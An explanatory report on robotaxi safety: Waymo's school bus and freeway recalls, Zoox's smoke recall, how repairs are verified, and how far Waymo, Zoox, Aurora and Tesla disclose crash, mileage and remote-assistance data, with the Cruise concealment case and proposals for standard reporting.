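The school bus incidents that led to Waymo's December 2025 recall did not change its injury figures, because no car hit anyone. According to the recall report, the incidents began after an August 2025 release changed how Waymo's software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software includes a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses. After the release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

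Each feature made sense separately, but it was wrong to assume that engineers could change the prediction software without affecting what the car does at a school bus. Waymo could have tested that assumption before release by simulating many cars that had already stopped for a bus and checking that they remained stopped.

Waymo's monitoring found the first case on 22 September, days after most of the fleet received the new software. On 30 October a safety committee ordered an urgent update, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The cars received 12 citations in that time. The Austin school district also documented 19 cases, including one in which a car set off again while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

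Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the district reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo had changed its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers are also a poor standard for this hazard. On 12 January 2026, a remote agent's wrong answer led a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin, and five human drivers passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

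The January incident involved a different assumption, that remote staff would answer correctly. An update that stopped the software from considering whether the car was blocking the bus could not have prevented it. In its new inquiry, which covers 2,895 vehicles, NHTSA therefore has to separate incidents caused by the software alone from those in which a person gave the car permission to go.

The November software update has not been shown to work, since NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is confidential and that the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, which is encouraging because it received 12 in seven weeks the previous autumn.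 But schools were closed for part of the time since March, and a citation requires someone to record the car and issue a ticket. If the cars did improve after March, the reason is probably later changes rather than the November update. Waymo could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed.

The company could also have limited the risk while it checked the repair, simply by not driving at the times when children get on and off buses. The Austin district asked it to do this, and NHTSA asked whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The January incident happened at 7.55 in the morning, so Waymo was evidently still driving in Austin at that hour.

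### Thirteen cars in closed lanes, then eleven more

Waymo had trouble with freeway roadworks for most of 2026. This timeline uses NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the first half of the year, and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) for the autumn.

| 2026 | What happened |
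|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway service starts to resume with new software |
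| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight more times. Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| A few days later | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall |

For the safety case to hold, a car had to recognise a closed lane and stay out of it. According to the first recall report, the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update was meant to correct both problems, and to slow the car if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help.

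California's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" despite those changes, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Keeping the cars off freeways removes the hazard for now, but Waymo still had no final fix for the software in late November, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

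The incidents also came in clusters, with five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three a few days after the November update. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread a closure at the same place, whereas a human driver may well avoid the previous driver's mistake. A fleet operator therefore needs to close a road to all its cars within minutes of the first error. Clustering also makes a Poisson interval too narrow, because the interval assumes that events are independent.

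The incidents listed in the second recall begin 14 weeks after freeway service resumed, so it would have been wrong to declare the repair a success after three months without one. The number of closures the cars handle correctly is better evidence than the number of weeks without an incident. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 varied closures without entering one. It could stage or simulate many of these closures, as long as it checked the simulated cones and signs against real ones.

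On the same day in November, Waymo filed another recall because its cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reported.

### One fire scene in Las Vegas

Zoox assumed that its existing smoke detection would be enough at a real fire, until one of its robotaxis drove into one. It then recalled all 105 vehicles. The Next Web counted this as the company's fourth software recall in about 13 months, and noted that NHTSA had already demanded fixes for vehicles that interfered with first responders. Emergency scenes were therefore a known weakness, even if this kind of smoke was new.

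Ordinary driving can't quickly show whether the update worked. Suppose Zoox's cars encounter smoke like this and fail once every 3 million miles on average. If the update did nothing, the fleet would still have a 37% chance of driving the next 3 million miles without another such failure. Zoox would need about 9 million miles without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

Zoox would learn more from driving towards artificial smoke on a closed course, with different densities, winds and light. The tests should include harmless steam, like that from manholes, to check that the new software doesn't brake for it unnecessarily. In its public account of the recall, Zoox describes an improvement in smoke detection but gives no results from tests like these, so outsiders can't treat the repair as verified.

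### Do recalls show that monitoring works?

Waymo describes its November recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology as it expands. This view is reasonable. The company found the first school bus incident itself and traced the cause to a particular release. It can also update every car it owns, whereas a carmaker has to persuade customers to accept a repair. A company that never issued a recall might have poor monitoring rather than perfect software.

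The opposing view is that validation should have caught these failures before the public encountered them, because even learner drivers have to deal with school buses, roadworks, smoke, flooding and police officers directing traffic. In February 2026 Waymo showed a flooded cul-de-sac among the scenes its new simulator could generate. In May it issued a recall because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The simulator's ability to generate a flooded scene does not show that Waymo had tested flooding on every kind of road.

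A first failure is consistent with either view. Waymo's August 2025 release combined two features in a way that engineers could plausibly have missed, and the company's monitoring caught the result within days. Failures that continue after a repair are much stronger evidence against a company's validation, because by then the company knows the hazard, has real examples to test with and has told the regulator that the remedy is in place. The school bus and freeway cases therefore count against Waymo's process for verifying repairs, even though its overall crash record is very good. The evidence on Zoox's repair is still inconclusive, because its fleet is too small for the absence of another fire incident to mean much.

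The recall system does little to close this gap. After the flood recall, NHTSA's recall chief, Ansley, reminded Waymo that it must send eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That makes sense for a faulty airbag, where the difficulty is getting owners to a garage. In the school bus recall, Waymo had updated every car before it filed the paperwork, but most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after the repair was 100% complete.

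Regulators could ask for evidence that a software remedy works before they let a company lift its restrictions. California can do this now, because Waymo needs the state's agreement to return to its freeways. The state could choose closures that Waymo's developers have never seen, watch how the cars handle them, and then require a report each time a car enters a closed lane, whether or not it crashes.

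## What each company discloses

California can require Waymo to report every time one of its cars enters a closed lane. But cyclists, passengers and city councils have to rely on what companies and regulators publish, and the safety information companies publish varies widely.

### Seven things to look for

Each of these items answers a different question, so it helps to check for them separately:

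- The safety case framework sets out how a company argues that its cars are safe. It contains no results.
- A numerical target commits the company to a result it would count as failure.
- A crash rate describes how the cars perform. A rate predicted from simulation is weaker evidence than one counted on the road.
- Driverless mileage lets outsiders calculate a rate for themselves.
- Crash descriptions separate a parked robotaxi that someone bumped from one that ran into a person.
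- An outside audit gives a second opinion, which is worth more if the auditor publishes what it examined.
- Remote assistance figures reveal how much the cars depend on people, through the number of staff and how often they help.

A company can publish a framework and announce an audit without giving a single number.

Disclosures can also mix figures from different dates. Waymo's *Our Approach to Safety* page reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but further down it gives the company's experience as "over 100 million miles". The 841 figure corresponds to the 271.3 million miles on Waymo's data hub, so dividing it by 100 million would overstate the benefit per mile by a factor of 2.7.

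Regular publication is better than occasional announcements, because a company that publishes when it likes can skip a bad quarter. Waymo updates its hub on the same schedule as the federal crash reports, so a gap would be obvious. Outsiders can also check some of the data. Waymo (2025) lists four downloadable files: miles by location, crashes with their federal report numbers, comparisons with human benchmarks, and the data behind the location-adjusted benchmark. Researchers can use the report numbers to look up crashes in NHTSA's data and dispute how Waymo classified them. The mileage is harder to check because NHTSA doesn't collect it.

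### Who publishes what

"Not found" in this table is weaker than "never published", since a company may have disclosed an item somewhere obscure.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Aurora | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case framework | Method, 2023; release criteria, 2025 | Summary, August 2026 | Claims, 2021; safety report, 2025 | Not found |
| Numerical target | Not found | "Significantly safer", with no number, August 2026 | Not found | Not found |
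| Crash rate | Measured, through June 2026 | Not found | Not found | Robotaxis: not found. Level 2: miles per major collision, late 2025 |
| Driverless mileage | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 3 million autonomous miles, August 2026 | More than 100,000, October 2025 | Not found |
| Crash descriptions | In federal data | In federal data | In federal data | Robotaxis: public since May 2026. Level 2: redacted as of October 2026 |
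| Outside audit | Safety case programme and remote assistance, announced November 2025 | Not found | Safety case, announced June 2026 | Not found |
| Remote staffing | About 70 agents for 3,000 cars, March 2026 | Answers to a senator, March 2026 | Answers to a senator, March 2026 | Answers to a senator, March 2026 |
| How often remote staff help | Refused, March 2026; California data for July to September 2026 | Refused, March 2026 | Refused, March 2026 | Refused, March 2026 |

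The row for numerical targets is the emptiest because Waymo and Zoox publish their methods but not their targets. Outsiders can still judge Waymo's results by comparing them with those of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage.

That description fits the United States better than China. Baidu announced in November 2025 that Apollo Go had covered more than 140 million kilometres (about 87 million miles) with no human driver. But readers can't calculate a crash rate from that distance without a matching list of crashes. Chinese operators send most of their safety evidence to the city authorities that issue permits.

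Among established carmakers, GM's claim for Super Cruise has a similar gap, because GM gives a distance but counts only crashes attributed to the system.

### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Most of what outsiders know about remote staff comes from a Senate inquiry. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, but according to a March letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), they refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

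Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. China's guidelines for driverless taxis require one remote safety operator for every three cars. An agent who answers occasional questions can serve more cars than an operator who has to watch them all the time, so the ratio means little unless the company also discloses how often its cars ask for help.

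California's data have since revealed part of what Waymo wouldn't disclose. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars in California stopped for remote help about once every 206 miles. That number seems to give rivals nothing to copy.

Companies also mean different things by remote help. The Next Web reports that Zoox's remote staff never drive the vehicle, while Tesla's remote staff sometimes do. A useful disclosure would give separate counts for advice and remote driving.

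### Self-assessments without a common test

NHTSA encourages developers of automated driving systems to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment, which covers 12 topics such as cybersecurity, crash protection and the operational design domain (ODD). The agency doesn't approve or grade these documents. Aurora's 2025 safety report was its fourth.

Aurora's report is detailed, and some of it is easy to check. It limits the trucks to public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, so anyone who saw one driving itself elsewhere would know that something had changed. Other details, such as sensor range, are harder to use. Aurora says its lidar can detect and track objects more than 450 metres away. If a competitor claimed 500 metres, its sensor might be better, or it might have tested with an easier target, such as a white truck instead of a strip of black tyre.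 Neither company has to disclose how often its sensor misses the object.

NHTSA would have to specify the object to be detected, the weather and an acceptable miss rate before readers could compare two systems. Without common tests, each company chooses its own evidence and decides when to update it. GM's 2018 self-assessment describes a robotaxi programme that GM has since shut down. Readers can use the self-assessments to learn how a system works, but not to determine which system is safer.

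### Seventeen redacted crashes

NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies file under the Standing General Order, but companies can ask it to withhold the written accounts. Tesla asked for this for every robotaxi crash it reported from the start of its service in 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles that redacted all of its accounts.

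In May 2026 Tesla refiled the reports with the accounts visible. They cover 17 crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| The software hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb or a parked tow truck | 5 |
| A remote operator drove into a fence or a barricade | 2 |
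| Other: a reversing car, a dog, and a kerb after a puncture | 3 |

The redactions had hidden nine crashes, seven of which Tesla could probably have done little to prevent. The other two matter most for judging whether the cars were ready to run without monitors. In both, the car was stuck and the monitor asked for help, and the remote operator took over and drove it into something at 8 or 9 mph.

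Secrecy also made Tesla's record harder to interpret fairly. In February, Fortune (2026) put Tesla's robotaxis at four to eight times worse than human drivers. Nobody could make the comparison fairer by leaving out trivial crashes, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo, because the crash accounts were still secret. In one of the 17 crashes, a car backed into a wooden pole at 1 mph, which few human drivers would report.

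Tesla has kept its accounts of robotaxi crashes public since then. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four more reports in July, including one of another crash involving a remote operator. According to a later filing, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph in September, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care.

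Tesla still redacts the details of crashes involving its Level 2 systems. In a June letter, Senators Edward J. Markey and Richard Blumenthal call it the only company that regularly does so (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July, the highest monthly total so far. Four were fatal, and none of the four had been publicly linked to the system. The record could mean only that owners drove more miles with the system on. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported a fatal crash in New Jersey. Tesla's filing confirms that the system was engaged but redacts the details, so readers can't tell whether the software or the driver steered the car across the median.

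### The Cybercab's one-sentence answer

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable federal safety standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification of an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

Zoox instead petitioned NHTSA for an exemption, which the agency approved in July with conditions (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Tesla's certification comes with none of those conditions.

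Tesla and NHTSA disagree about which standards are "applicable" to the Cybercab. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports Tesla's position that the rules on manual controls don't cover an autonomous car. That has some logic, since mirrors are no use in a car without a driver. But the brake standard requires a foot control, and Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) reports NHTSA's view that a manufacturer can't certify a car to that provision without one. The agency is rewriting eight standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and told reporters that the existing ones stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). This favours NHTSA's reading, since rewriting the standards would be less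 urgent if they already exempted cars like the Cybercab.

NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), dated 10 September, contains 21 requests. NHTSA wanted to know:

- how many Cybercabs there are, where they operate and in what conditions
- which standards Tesla considers inapplicable, and why
- whether Tesla relied on temporary controls to certify the car, and how it could then legally remove them
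- any evidence that the car fails a standard, even from a test that Tesla considered invalid

The last of these requests is particularly good because it stops a company from reporting only the tests it passed. A Tesla officer had to swear that the answers were complete and correct. Tesla could face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer fully or truthfully, and falsifying or withholding information can lead to up to 15 years in prison.

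Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the public version of the answers read "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

Tesla's confidentiality claim covers the entire file, which is too broad. Some of the engineering analysis could well help a competitor, but NHTSA also asked whether the car has an inside rear-view mirror, which any passenger could see. NHTSA has the full answers, and its chief counsel decides whether such claims are valid and could require Tesla to release the parts that aren't secret. There is a precedent for withholding everything, though. In 2025 Tesla answered questions about its Austin robotaxi service, including the size of the fleet, and Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought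 Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that no public version was available.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* that the agency is examining the vehicle, not the software. Publishing the whole file could therefore explain how a car without a pedal met the brake standard, but not how often it fails to brake for a pedestrian.

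### What withholding information cost Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings with officials, its staff played a video of the crash but didn't describe the dragging aloud, and connection problems interrupted some showings. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator.

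The fines, about $2.1 million in total, were trivial for a company of that size. Losing its permits hurt the company far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the concealment wasn't the only reason GM stopped.

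Cruise would have faced a recall in any case because its car dragged a person. But a human driver had caused the first collision, and robotaxi companies have since survived serious recalls. Waymo told NHTSA about its collision with a child in Santa Monica on the day it happened.

### Are the reasons for secrecy any good?

In March 2026 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers about eight crashes confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) argues that releasing them would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. This is a plausible reason to protect sensor logs, which could show competitors which signals Tesla considers worth recording, but a poor reason to withhold a three-sentence account of a car backing into a pole. Tesla's rivals publish such accounts, and Tesla released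 its own for robotaxis two months later. Electrek reports that Tesla had also objected that competitors could use crash data to assess its progress, but passengers and regulators need to assess that progress too.

Companies also fear lawsuits. Waymo's safety case has a column in which staff record counterarguments, and a lawyer for an injured cyclist could read one to a jury. Staff who expected that might stop writing down their doubts. This is a good reason to keep internal debate private, but not to withhold mileage or the basic facts of a crash, which a court could obtain anyway. American law already makes a similar distinction for NTSB investigations. Lawyers can't use the board's accident reports, which give its conclusions about the cause, as evidence in a damages case, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

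The third worry is that people will make bad comparisons. For example, Zoox's collision rate can't be meaningfully compared with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The Next Web reports that NHTSA had logged 123 collisions of Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. Dividing that by Zoox's 3 million miles gives 41 per million, about 60 times Waymo's rate. But the 123 include minor contacts, and some may involve Zoox's test cars, whose miles may not be in the 3 million.

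But people make this mistake because they lack the right numbers, so withholding more of them won't help. NHTSA calls its crash reports an early warning of defects and says it didn't design them for scorecards, but companies publish scorecards anyway. According to Markey and Blumenthal, Tesla compared its airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that makes human drivers look worse.

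### What openness can and can't do

The basic argument for openness is that pedestrians and other drivers did not agree to share the road with these cars. Brooks (2026), who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that under the draft SELF DRIVE Act a safety case would be a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He supports another bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which would write NHTSA's crash-reporting order into law and extend it to incidents without a crash. NHTSA can currently weaken or withdraw the order at any time.

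Because Waymo publishes its mileage, IIHS could test the company's safety claims, and it broadly confirmed them. Outsiders have also found failures. The Austin school district, for example, recorded Waymo cars passing its school buses.

It's less clear that disclosure makes a company's cars safer. Waymo publishes more than its competitors and still had repeated failures around school buses and freeway roadworks. Publishing crash rates can also make carmakers look safer when their cars send back little data, because those carmakers learn of fewer crashes. The remedy is to define in advance which events to count and have someone check the total against other records, such as insurance claims and police reports.

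### Figures that would allow a comparison

Markey and Blumenthal want NHTSA to collect miles travelled, fleet size, crash severity, road type, operating conditions and the method behind any public safety claim, along with traffic violations and other incidents that don't involve a crash. That is a good start. A workable minimum would be:

- monthly miles by city and road type, and how many of them the car drove empty
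- every reportable crash in fixed severity classes, with a written account and the software version
- failures at stopped school buses, closed lanes and emergency scenes, with the number of each that the cars encountered
- requests for remote help per 1,000 miles, and how often staff drove the car themselves
- the company's target for each severity, as a ratio to a stated human benchmark, published before the results

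For Level 2 cars, companies should give the same figures for manual driving in the same models, and use the federal order's 30-second window to decide which crashes count.

Companies should publish crash counts as well as rates. Suppose one fleet has two injury crashes in 4 million miles and another has 20 in 40 million. Both have a rate of 0.5 per million miles, but the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 1.8 for the small fleet and from 0.3 to 0.8 for the large one. The small fleet might be several times safer or several times more dangerous than the large one, which readers couldn't tell from the rates alone.

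Little of this would expose how the software works. Companies could report the software version as a code that changes with each release, which would let researchers notice a bad update without learning what was in it. Mileage by city reveals how fast a business is growing, but Waymo already publishes it and has kept expanding. NHTSA could make the biggest improvement by adding monthly mileage to the reports that companies already have to file.
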